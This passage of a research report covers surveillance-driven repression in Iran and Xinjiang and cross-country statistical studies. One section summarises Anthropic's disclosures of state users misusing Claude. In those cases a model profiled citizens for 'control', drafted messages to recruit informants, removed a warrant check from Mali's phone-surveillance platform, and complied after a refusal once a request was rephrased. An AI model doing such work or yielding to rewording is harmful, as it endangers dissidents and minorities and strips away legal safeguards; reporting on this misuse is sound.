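| Finding the owner | The police system checks vehicle records | No |
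| Warning the owner | The system sends a text message | No |
| Impounding the car | Police summon the owner, or stop the car on the road | Only if a camera spots the plate |
| Prosecution | A court considers police reports and pictures | No |

The Nazer app is open to police and to civilians the authorities have vetted. The user picks an offence, such as "removal of hijab", and enters the place, time and number plate. This flags the vehicle, and the owner gets a text within moments. In September 2024 police extended the app to cover women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

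People decide whether a woman has broken the dress code, because this step is hard to automate. Holistic Resilience points out that cameras can recognise faces, but whether a slipped scarf is an offence is a matter of judgement. The group found that in the 2025 campaign in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan, police identified women through number plates, phones and official registries, not their faces.

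Databases make informers far more useful to a repressive state. In the past, someone who saw a woman driving without a headscarf had to find a police officer, who then had to catch the car. Now the informer needs only the plate number. HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, estimated that the authorities acted against 30,629 women over the dress code in 2024 and arrested at least 644 of them, or about 2%. Police could not easily have arrested the rest, but the authorities could act against them without an arrest.

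The table's second column also shows how mistakes can occur. The registry identifies the car's owner, who may not have been in it. A neighbour with a grudge could also make a false report, which better cameras would not correct. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), from the UN mission on Iran, reports that some women received warnings although they had been at home, and some men received texts about female relatives. The messages gave no time, place or evidence, so the recipients had little to contest.

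### What a flagged car can lead to

Losing a car is a serious penalty for many families. In May 2025 one woman learned by text that police had identified her for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange a two-week impoundment of her car through the police website. Women told the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran that they had lost weeks of income or could not drive sick parents to hospital. Police stopped one woman near Tehran, took her car and left her and her family on the highway.

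Courts can add further punishment. In the 2024 judgments the mission examined, most women paid fines, and judges treated "pictures submitted by the police" as proof of indecency. In November 2024 the authorities gave Roshnak Alishah 14 lashes after she posted a video of herself, with her hair uncovered, confronting a man on a motorcycle.

In the worst known case involving a flagged car, a police officer in the northern city of Noor shot at a car in July 2024 and paralysed a passenger, Arezou Badri, a 31-year-old mother of two. Police said the driver had ignored an order to stop and that the incident had nothing to do with the headscarf. The officer later returned to work at the same station. The mission found that police had already registered the car for dress-code offences. It did not establish that the flag led to the stop, but a system that directs armed police to cars creates more chances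 for such shootings.

### Finding women on foot

In spring 2025 women on foot, who could not be identified by a number plate, began reporting warning texts in Isfahan, Tehran and Mashhad. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran received credible information that authorities in Isfahan had combined surveillance cameras with contactless card readers and devices that imitate phone masts. A fake mast collects the identification numbers of nearby phones, and the SIM registry links those numbers to names. On a busy street it will pick up dozens of phones, so the authorities still have to work out which one belongs to the woman without a headscarf.

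Facial recognition could solve that problem, so the FindFace contracts matter even if police have relied on other methods. The clearest reported use of such software against women was at Amirkabir University in Tehran, which reportedly installed it at an entrance in April 2024. Guards turned away about 200 women who were not wearing a chador, a full-length cloak, along with men in T-shirts. The guards could see what people were wearing, so the software would have helped mainly by recording names. Nobody appears to have traced a dress-code penalty to a FindFace match.

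### Enforcement since 2025

The authorities continued to enforce the dress code for most of 2025. Officials in Isfahan province counted more than 97,500 warnings during the New Year holiday in March. Between late June and early September, police and other agencies closed over 50 cafes, restaurants, shops and wedding halls for serving uncovered women. In October a Tehran official announced plans for 80,000 trained volunteers to enforce the dress code, and police updated the Nazer app. In February 2026 the government made a concession by formally allowing women to get motorcycle licences.

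American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kaviani, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, reports that patrols have largely vanished from the streets and that uncovered hair is common, although the change is uneven. In September, AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) described a state reluctant to enforce the dress code, despite pressure from hard-liners, as war and economic trouble mounted. Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, found the leadership divided over enforcement.

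The relaxation may not last. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new Tehran court for "moral security" and cites BBC Persian on the return of the morality police. The law has not changed, and there is no sign that police have given up Nazer or the vehicle records.

The past few years nevertheless suggest that people can resist such a system with some success. More women left their hair uncovered while the surveillance was expanding. A warning text frightens people less when many of their friends have received one, and a government at war may not want to impound thousands of cars. Women's refusal to comply seems to have limited enforcement more than any Iranian court has.

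### The protests of December 2025 and January 2026

Protests over the cost of living began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Demonstrators soon demanded a change of leadership. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off internet, mobile and landline services, and killings escalated. Witnesses told the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran that security forces fired into crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. Some protesters burned vehicles and attacked buildings, including a mosque.

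Estimates of the number of dead differ by a factor of about ten:

| Who gives the figure | Deaths | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an Iranian state body | 3,117 | Includes security forces and 690 people it called "rioters" |
| HRANA | Over 7,000 | Includes up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces |
| Abdelilah and Métézeau | More than 30,000 | Early estimates for 48 hours in January |

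The state has an obvious reason to give a low figure. A forensic doctor said on state television that one morgue near Tehran had received over 900 bodies between 8 and 11 January. HRANA's estimate seems the best supported of the three, because it comes from a 50-day record of the protests and the UN investigators consider the group credible. Abdelilah and Métézeau do not name a source for the highest figure, but the communications blackout makes it hard to rule out. The UN mission gave no total of its own.

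Mass arrests followed, and by 17 February the judiciary had referred 10,538 people for prosecution. One rights group estimated over 50,000 arrests by the end of that month. Human Rights Watch (2026) documented beatings, sexual violence and forced disappearances, and analysed 139 broadcast videos of coerced confessions. By the time the UN mission finished its paper, courts had sentenced at least two people to death, including a 19-year-old whom the court had not allowed to choose his own lawyer.

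### Did police use facial recognition on the protesters?

Security forces used footage from street cameras and drones to find protesters, according to witnesses and state media reports cited by Human Rights Watch. These accounts do not establish whether software matched the faces or officers recognised people by eye.

The claim that FindFace helped rests on inference. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher who examined the leaked documents for Abdelilah and Métézeau, assumes it was running in January because the state needed every resource it had. The journalists say nobody can verify this on the ground. Fatemi's inference is reasonable because security agencies had software for searching recorded video and arrested many people at home days after the protests, as one would expect if they were using recordings to identify people.

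But police had other ways to find people. They searched phones at checkpoints and raided a hospital where injured protesters were being treated. People under torture also give names. Milad Ebrahimi, a protester with a gunshot wound, stayed away from hospital for fear of arrest, but the Revolutionary Guards took him from his home on 1 February. It is not known how they found him. Many protesters wore masks or hoods, and some knocked down cameras, which would have made face searches less useful.

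In an earlier case, during the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, a bank's camera filmed a man named Mansur handing out leaflets. Security forces obtained the recording and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. She was seriously injured while intelligence officers pursued her and still has neurological damage. Facial recognition may have helped the security forces identify Mansur, but a bank clerk who knew him could also have recognized him in the footage.

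Iran's security agencies have not published a count of facial recognition matches like the one Delhi Police gave a court. Without a case file or search log from January, the use of FindFace remains likely but unproven. The shootings did by far the most harm, and they did not require police to identify anybody.

### When the surveillance is lawful

In Buenos Aires and Kenya, judges could rule against the police by applying domestic law, because the police had broken it. In Iran, however, a woman who uncovers her hair in a car has broken the law, and the police who report her are enforcing it. In April 2024 Khamenei said that the government and judiciary were legally obliged to enforce the dress code, and all women, whatever their religion, to follow it.

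If Iran adopted every safeguard that reformers recommend elsewhere, police would check each license plate, log their searches, obtain warrants and attach a photograph to every warning. Fewer women would receive warning texts by mistake, but those who had uncovered their hair would be punished more reliably. A proportionality test would help these women only if a court were willing to rule against the dress code itself.

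Iran's parliament has written a statute on police facial recognition, as campaigners in Britain and India have asked their parliaments to do, but Iran's would make matters worse. The Hijab and Chastity law would require police to use cameras and artificial intelligence to identify offenders. Banks, companies and public bodies would have to give police their footage and access to people's identity and location data. Women could face fines of up to $12,000 and up to ten years in prison.

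The law was due to take effect in December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it. A government spokeswoman said some provisions could have had "social consequences", which suggests that officials feared another uprising. The UN's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025) found that the authorities had begun applying some of the law's measures anyway. The president had still not signed the law in early 2026.

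Stricter compliance with Iranian law would therefore help some people, including women who receive false warnings and detainees tortured by guards, but not women who refuse to cover their hair. Even the rules on defence lawyers favour the state, because defendants in national security cases can use only lawyers approved by the head of the judiciary.

The government denies violating anyone's rights. Its reply to the UN investigators, the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Clarification Note*, calls the headscarf an integral part of the country's identity and accuses them of basing general charges on single, unconfirmed cases. Their reliance on anonymous witnesses is a weakness, but Iran could have reduced it by letting the investigators into the country. It also answered only 12 of their 44 letters. Much of the evidence on dress-code enforcement comes from Iranian officials, who have publicly announced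 the impoundments, cameras and volunteer patrols.

International law offers a standard that Iran's parliament cannot change. The UN mission concluded in 2024 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the authorities had committed gender persecution, a crime against humanity, during the 2022 protests. That standard is hard to enforce. In December 2025, a group of women harmed in the 2022 crackdown filed a criminal complaint against 40 Iranian officials in Argentina, whose courts can try such crimes wherever they happen. A conviction there could restrict where those officials travel but could not make Iranian police return a car or delete a woman's record.

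## China: predictive policing in Xinjiang

China's government says the country belongs to the Global South, but this is disputed because China is far richer and more powerful than Uganda or Pakistan. Its case shows how a state can use surveillance tools when it has ample money, data and police, and no independent courts. Officials in Xinjiang, a region in China's north-west, detained huge numbers of people for things that Chinese law did not forbid, whereas Iran's police enforced a dress code that was written into law.

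About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, and nearly 200 people died, most of them from China's Han majority. Attackers killed dozens more civilians from 2013 onwards. After Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in 2016, police recruited more than 30,000 officers and the security budget passed $4.4 billion, according to press reports summarised by CCAS, an Indian research centre. Credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to a million.

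### From data to detention

Officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by the state-owned military contractor CETC, to choose many of these detainees. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform from procurement notices that Xinjiang's police had posted since August 2016. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) has much more detail because the group had obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. The researchers could not log in or reach the platform's servers, so they learned what instructions officers received through the app but not how the central system worked.

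The process had four steps:

1. Sensors and officials collected data. Cameras and checkpoints recorded movements, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials added details on home visits, including a person's height, blood type and car colour. The platform linked everything to the person's national identity number.
2. The platform flagged people whose records looked irregular.
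3. It sent an "investigative mission" to a local officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, filled in a form and reported whether police should investigate further.
4. Officials decided whether to detain the person. Neither courts nor prosecutors appear to have taken part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

| What led to a flag | Records used | What the officer had to find out |
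| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone other than the owner refuelled a car | Number plates and identity cards at petrol stations | Whether the driver had borrowed or bought the car |
| A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity | Meter readings | Whether it had new appliances, building work or suspicious tools |
| A phone went "off-grid" | Phone location | Why it had disappeared |
| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Travel records | Where they went, why, and whom they knew there |

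The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. Police found WhatsApp on the phone of one man who lived abroad and travelled back regularly. He told them that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and his wife sent a receipt for the phone. The authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

The platform also restricted people outside the camps. When it recognised someone at a checkpoint, it could prompt officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after his release from a detention centre, then set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places.

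### The Aksu List

A leaked spreadsheet known as the Aksu List names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture and gives a short reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) makes a good case that the list, which came from an anonymous source, is genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. The entry for a woman the researchers call Ms. T included a foreign phone number, and her sister answered when they rang it. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017, and the entry gave the length of the calls in seconds.

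Other reasons went back much further. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and in 2013 one woman had travelled to Kashgar and stayed overnight in Hotan. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list but did not accuse any of them of violence. About four-fifths of that group were listed because a relative had shared banned material or been detained for terrorism.

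### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) shows how often a flag led to detention. It is one of several secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. The bulletin covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, where the platform flagged 24,412 people between 19 and 25 June.

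| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily" not detained | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Held on criminal charges or suspicion | 706 | 3% |

The outcomes don't account for 419 people, and some of the prefecture figures in the English translation don't add up, but these errors are too small to change the overall pattern. Within about a week, officials had detained two-thirds of the people flagged, sending 22 to camps for each one they held in a criminal case. At that pace, they would have sent more than 800,000 people to camps in a year, which makes the estimate of up to a million plausible, although that week may not have been typical.

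Local officials still had some influence on the outcome. Hotan prefecture sent about three-quarters of its flagged people to camps, while Kezhou sent less than a third. Part of the difference may come from who was on each list, or from how many people officers could find. Some of the flagged people had moved away, and some were dead but other people were using their identity cards.

Officials also reversed the burden of proof. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) ordered them to investigate 40,557 users of a file-sharing app and send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training". Under that rule, a false alarm leads to preventive detention unless the person can disprove a suspicion nobody has clearly stated.

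### How much of it was AI?

Machine learning was used in the collection stage. Some of the cameras recognised faces, and Sania and colleagues cite several algorithms connected to the cameras that were meant to identify Uyghurs by appearance. They also conclude that simple rules, rather than learned predictions, determined who was detained.

The leaked bulletins mostly support the view that the policing platform uses simple methods. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) flags at least 4,122 people because someone had used the same identity card to open and close an account three times or more, a check that requires only counting. Bulletin No. 20 relied on a comparison that an ordinary database can do. The platform checked 1.87 million Uyghur users of a file-sharing app, roughly one Uyghur in six, against lists of fugitives, unauthorised imams, people who had gone abroad and others.

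Bulletin No. 14 describes something slightly more sophisticated. People could carry several "tags", each with a weight, and local officials were to choose a harsher measure for a more dangerous combination. The bulletin gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

risk score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ,

where each *t* is 1 if the tag applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the tag's weight. Officials can set such weights by hand, or software can learn them from past cases. Learning to predict terrorism would require records of many real attackers, and there were few. Software that learned from past detentions would mainly learn whom officials liked to detain.

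James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, reached the opposite conclusion, telling ICIJ that the platform was a machine-learning system that replaced human judgement. CETC had announced in 2016 that it would analyse everyday behaviour to predict terrorism, and it opened a research laboratory with Xinjiang's police the following year. This suggests that the authorities wanted learned prediction, but it is weak evidence that they had it in 2017, since contractors tend to advertise their products as advanced. How the central system works is still not publicly known, so it may have used learned prediction, but counting, matching and weighting could have produced every selection described in the public bulletins.

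Arrest quotas explain much of the rest. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that officers began detaining people at random to meet their area's quota, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. The official also said that there were too many checks to do properly, and that officers later faked them. If the platform had lost track of someone, they would ask whether the person had been working in the fields, accept a yes and record that everything was fine.

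The quotas could have filled the camps without any software, as earlier political campaigns in China had done. Police also relied heavily on people to watch their neighbours. The Intercept (2021) reported on a leaked Urumqi police database that contained large amounts of information from community informants, along with phone, banking and health records. The platform extended surveillance beyond what informants and officers could do alone. A neighbour would probably not know that Ms. T's sister had rung four times, and no team of officers could compare 1.87 million app users with a dozen lists by hand.

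### The Chinese government's account

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It described the camps as vocational training centres that prevent terrorism, where trainees learn Mandarin and job skills and can go home regularly. It said Xinjiang had suffered thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 but none in the following three years.

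The violence before 2016 was real, and a fall in attacks would be a benefit. But detaining up to a million people might reduce attacks even if officials chose them badly, so the fall cannot show that the platform found terrorists. The Aksu List suggests that it mostly did not. The claim about the centres also conflicts with the leaked manual for running them, which requires double-locked dormitory doors, measures to prevent escape and a stay of at least a year. Specialists who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them authentic.

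### The platform since 2018

By 2019, officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and welfare. In one county, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a programme that moved Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC had built a similar system for about $43 million in Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not determine how officials there used it.

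*Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, describes the Xinjiang platform as still in operation. C4ADS also found references to American and Taiwanese technology in regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centre projects. Its later study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), shows that police in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong are buying AI-enabled biometric equipment. That study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

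Such records show what police ordered but not how well it works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an earlier analysis of 76,000 procurement notices from across the country, called the coordination of China's surveillance systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. No public count like the one for June 2017 seems to exist for any recent week, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the platform flags today or what happens to them.

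### Language models in police offices

More recently, people conducting surveillance have used language models, the software behind chatbots, for office work that used to require analysts and translators. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's records of its own users. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of accounts in China that used its Claude models for surveillance before it banned the accounts.

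| User, as Anthropic identified it | What the model did |
| --- | --- |
| A city's cyber police unit | Helped query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents |
| A police academy student | Named ten private citizens for "control", such as coercive questioning or close monitoring |
| A local state security bureau | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and a manual for using AI in this work |
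| A religious affairs intelligence office | Turned sources in several languages into Chinese files on clergy and activists |
| A probable state contractor | Scored news and posts for political sensitivity and drafted briefings for officials |

In the police academy case, the model first refused to produce a report, then complied after the student rephrased the request. Another user, possibly a state security contractor, didn't know Arabic but tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The model wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user looked especially for people with family still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could threaten.

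This kind of translation could matter a great deal inside China, where few Han officials read Uyghur or Tibetan. A law that came into force in 2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from passing on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, predict that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules so broad. The cases Anthropic describes involve a model translating Arabic, which has far more training text than Uyghur or Tibetan, so they do not show how well it would translate those languages.

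Anthropic claims that the religious affairs office once comprised many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month with a single office and an AI assistant. The company does not give staff numbers before and after the change, and its fuller account describes one operator doing a team's work. Some of the other uses were modest. The probable contractor processed about 15 to 30 foreign articles a day, which one person could read in a morning.

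The company sees only activity on its own service, chose its most notable cases and had low or medium confidence about who was behind some of the accounts. It also benefits from appearing vigilant. Still, Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a similar disclosure by OpenAI about a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who edited reports on operations against dissidents. Officials who use Chinese models on government computers would not appear in either company's reports, so the practice is probably more common than these cases suggest.

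### Could a poorer state copy Xinjiang?

Xinjiang's system required a great deal of labour. Besides the new police, the government had sent 200,000 officials since 2014 to visit and watch people at home. If a language model can do the work of many analysts, a state with much less money might seem able to build the same system.

Mass detention is expensive because of the guards, buildings and home visits, which language models do not replace. A rough calculation suggests that the models would save little labour. Suppose that an analyst needs 15 minutes to prepare each name, that two officers spend two hours each checking it, and that camps need one member of staff for every ten detainees. Processing the 24,412 names from one week in June 2017 would take about 150 analysts and 2,400 officers working full-time. If detentions continued at that week's pace for a year and nobody was released, the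 camps would need over 80,000 staff. A model that did all the analysts' work would save less than 1% of the total labour. The time and staffing assumptions are invented, but if the analysis took ten times as long, the saving would still be under 2%.

AI models could make a system like Xinjiang's harsher without making it much cheaper. Some exhausted officers faked their checks, which let some people escape further investigation. Software that compared an officer's form with the villager's phone location would expose the faked checks.

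Poorer states can copy the selection of targets more easily than the mass detention. Most governments do not need to detain a million people to stay in power, and detaining a few hundred organisers and journalists may be enough. In another of Anthropic's cases, Iranian operatives analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Uganda and Kenya already have officers who can abduct that many people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

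Mali, one of the world's poorest countries, has gone furthest in this direction. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in the capital used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. An officer can enter any phone number and get a written file on its user. The platform can also recognise a voice when the speaker changes SIM cards, flag people who use VPNs and match them with the national biometric registry.

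Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the model remove the warrant check from the part of the platform that writes the files. A Malian officer can get a file without asking anyone outside the agency, whereas Kenyan detectives had to send Safaricom a letter. Anthropic does not connect the platform to any arrest, though human rights investigators have separately documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

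Besides the consultant, the state needed access to every phone network, a population registry and its own computers to build the platform. Many poorer governments already have the network access and the registry, because they have made phone companies register SIM cards and cooperate with the security services. Poor records would put false information in the files, as outdated warrants did in São Paulo, but an agency that answers to no court has little reason to care. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but by then the agency was running the platform on its own machines with other models, so the ban did not stop it.

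## Statistical studies across countries

Officials in Xinjiang, Kampala and Tehran would have jailed some of their opponents without any surveillance software, and a single case can rarely show how many fewer. Statistical studies try to estimate that difference by comparing many places or years. To find out whether the risk is distinct where law is weak, researchers would ideally fit an equation such as

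R = a + bS + cL + d(S × L),

where *R* is the amount of repression in a country, *S* the amount of surveillance technology, and *L* the weakness of its legal limits on government. A positive *c* means that countries with weak law repress more with or without the technology, which few people doubt. A positive *b* means that the technology adds repression even where law is strong. If *d* is positive, the same equipment adds more repression where law is weaker. Most of the research covers one political system at a time, usually China's, so it says little about *d*.

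### Protests and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial recognition companies.

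The economists compared each prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures are spread, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. This means that about 18 extra events led to roughly 0.7 of an extra contract, a modest response given that the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter.

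Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether protests lead Chinese cities to buy more surveillance cameras. A correlation between the two would not prove this, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. When people are protesting across China, a thunderstorm over one city changes the chance of a protest there for reasons unrelated to the police budget. If camera purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helps to predict, the unrest is probably the cause.

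The economists started with 18 daily weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, and combined them with each other and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then related purchases to the predicted unrest instead of actual unrest, and found an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

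This method works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest alone. Storms can also damage a local economy, but allowing for local income and government revenue left the result almost unchanged. A bigger weakness is that weather alone does not predict unrest strongly, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere. The estimate also varies with how the software randomly divides the data. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, well below the published figure, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

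### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it, across places with different amounts of police facial recognition. They used weather because police buy more of the software in places with more unrest, so simply comparing levels of unrest could make it look useless even if it worked. Where police had an average amount of the software, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had bought one standard deviation more of it, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less.

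Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect of this kind, so a general liking for new technology among local governments doesn't seem to explain the result. The result also held after accounting for earlier police hiring. But police chose how much to buy, and the study does not rule out that they adopted other measures at the same time, such as closer censorship or more informers.

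The estimate is also imprecise. In the basic version, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together weakened the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone did not weaken it. But places with more of both had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because police had bought the most where unrest kept recurring.

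Police departments that bought facial recognition software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some evidence that the software saves labour, although Xinjiang recruited tens of thousands of officers while it was building its system.

The study measures unrest, so it cannot show whether police arrested the organisers or people stayed at home out of fear. It also does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

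### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) tracks 1,488 deals for AI surveillance technology among the 100 largest economies between 2008 and 2021, mostly using company announcements and news reports. It uses Polity democracy scores to divide the buyers into 48 strong democracies and 52 weak democracies and autocracies.

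| Seller | Average deals per strong democracy | Average deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals overall, partly because they are richer. After adjustment for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as strong democracies to import surveillance AI, but less likely to import other advanced goods. The claim in the study's abstract that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" therefore holds mainly in comparison with their imports of other advanced technology.

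China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a comparable strong democracy. Chinese aid did not explain the gap. The United States was no more likely to sell to weak democracies or autocracies over the whole period, and until 2017 its sales went more to strong democracies.

Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy the technology from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a deal that year. There was no such increase for strong democracies, for purchases from the United States or for imports of other advanced Chinese goods. These results fit the idea that governments with few legal limits want the technology for political control.

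The evidence for a link with unrest is not strong, though. The lower estimate could be due to chance, and the higher ones are only just statistically significant. The measure of unrest is very broad, covering official investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Purchases rose in the same year as the unrest but not in the next, which is a little odd because large public contracts often take longer.

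Beraja and colleagues then compared election quality in 2005–2007 with election quality at the end of the period. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, quality fell further in those that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Strong democracies that bought it showed no consistent decline. The researchers think it more likely that governments seeking more control bought surveillance tools and weakened elections as part of the same effort than that the tools caused the decline. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest.

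The American figures support that reading. Weak democracies and autocracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest had a decline of similar size, although the estimate is less certain. The seller may therefore matter less than the buyer's reasons for buying.

The study's figures on democratisation are suggestive at best. Of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. A gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine if the imports made no difference.

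### Digital repression and the survival of dictatorships

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied what happens to dictatorships that control the internet more tightly. Their score for 2001 to 2017 combines experts' ratings of six practices: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and promoting state-controlled social media. Only monitoring is surveillance in the ordinary sense, and the score does not include facial recognition.

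When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Dictatorships faced at least one protest in 58% of years, so most still had protests. Torture and political killings by the state increased as digital repression increased.

Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools make violence more effective, because security forces that know who their opponents are can target them, rather than replacing violence by letting governments prevent protests quietly. If so, the technology makes identification easier and its consequences worse. Another explanation is that governments that feel threatened increase digital repression and violence at the same time. Frantz and colleagues found that changes in digital repression helped to predict later violence and not the reverse,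 which supports their view but doesn't rule out a common cause.

The evidence that digital repression keeps dictators in power is weaker. Regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression were 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%. But when the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, they found almost no effect. They also found no reliable difference between regimes when they used some other statistical methods. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

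In the expert ratings, dictatorships had only slightly more capacity than democracies to control the internet, but they used digital repression far more. Political limits therefore seem to explain more of the difference in use than technology does. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repressed more than their technical capacity would suggest, because shutting down the internet requires little skill.

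Daminov found a similar mismatch among 83 non-democratic regimes. Some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it much more. Weak states can repress people with simple systems, even if sceptics are right to doubt that they can run complicated ones.

### Cameras and political prisoners

The expert ratings cover whole countries, and a country's wars, elections and economic crises can affect both surveillance and repression. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) avoids some of this problem by comparing about 3,000 counties within China. It studies the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that began with population databases, identity scanners in hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If someone on a police list buys a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerts their local police, who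 can stop them from travelling.

Because the police ministry introduced the project in stages, Xu could use the same difference-in-differences method as the study of Smart Sampa. By 2005 about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase. Their counties then increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than other counties did. Two methods that adjust for earlier differences between the counties gave lower estimates of 3.6% and 6.9%. These figures exclude most of the project's cost but include money for fighting ordinary crime, and they cover only two years after the first phase. The police in these prefectures may also have been unusually keen, since the ministry gave them awards for their work on the project.

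The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, where the systems began working in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Xu compared these counties with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, nearly double the usual rate. Across all 660 counties, that would be roughly 60 extra known prisoners a year. The result held when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is unusually heavy, were excluded.

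This is probably the best statistical evidence that cameras increase repression, because it is based on counts of people the state detained. Its main weakness is that the records include only prisoners whom human rights groups heard about. By 2017 the difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot test either explanation with his data.

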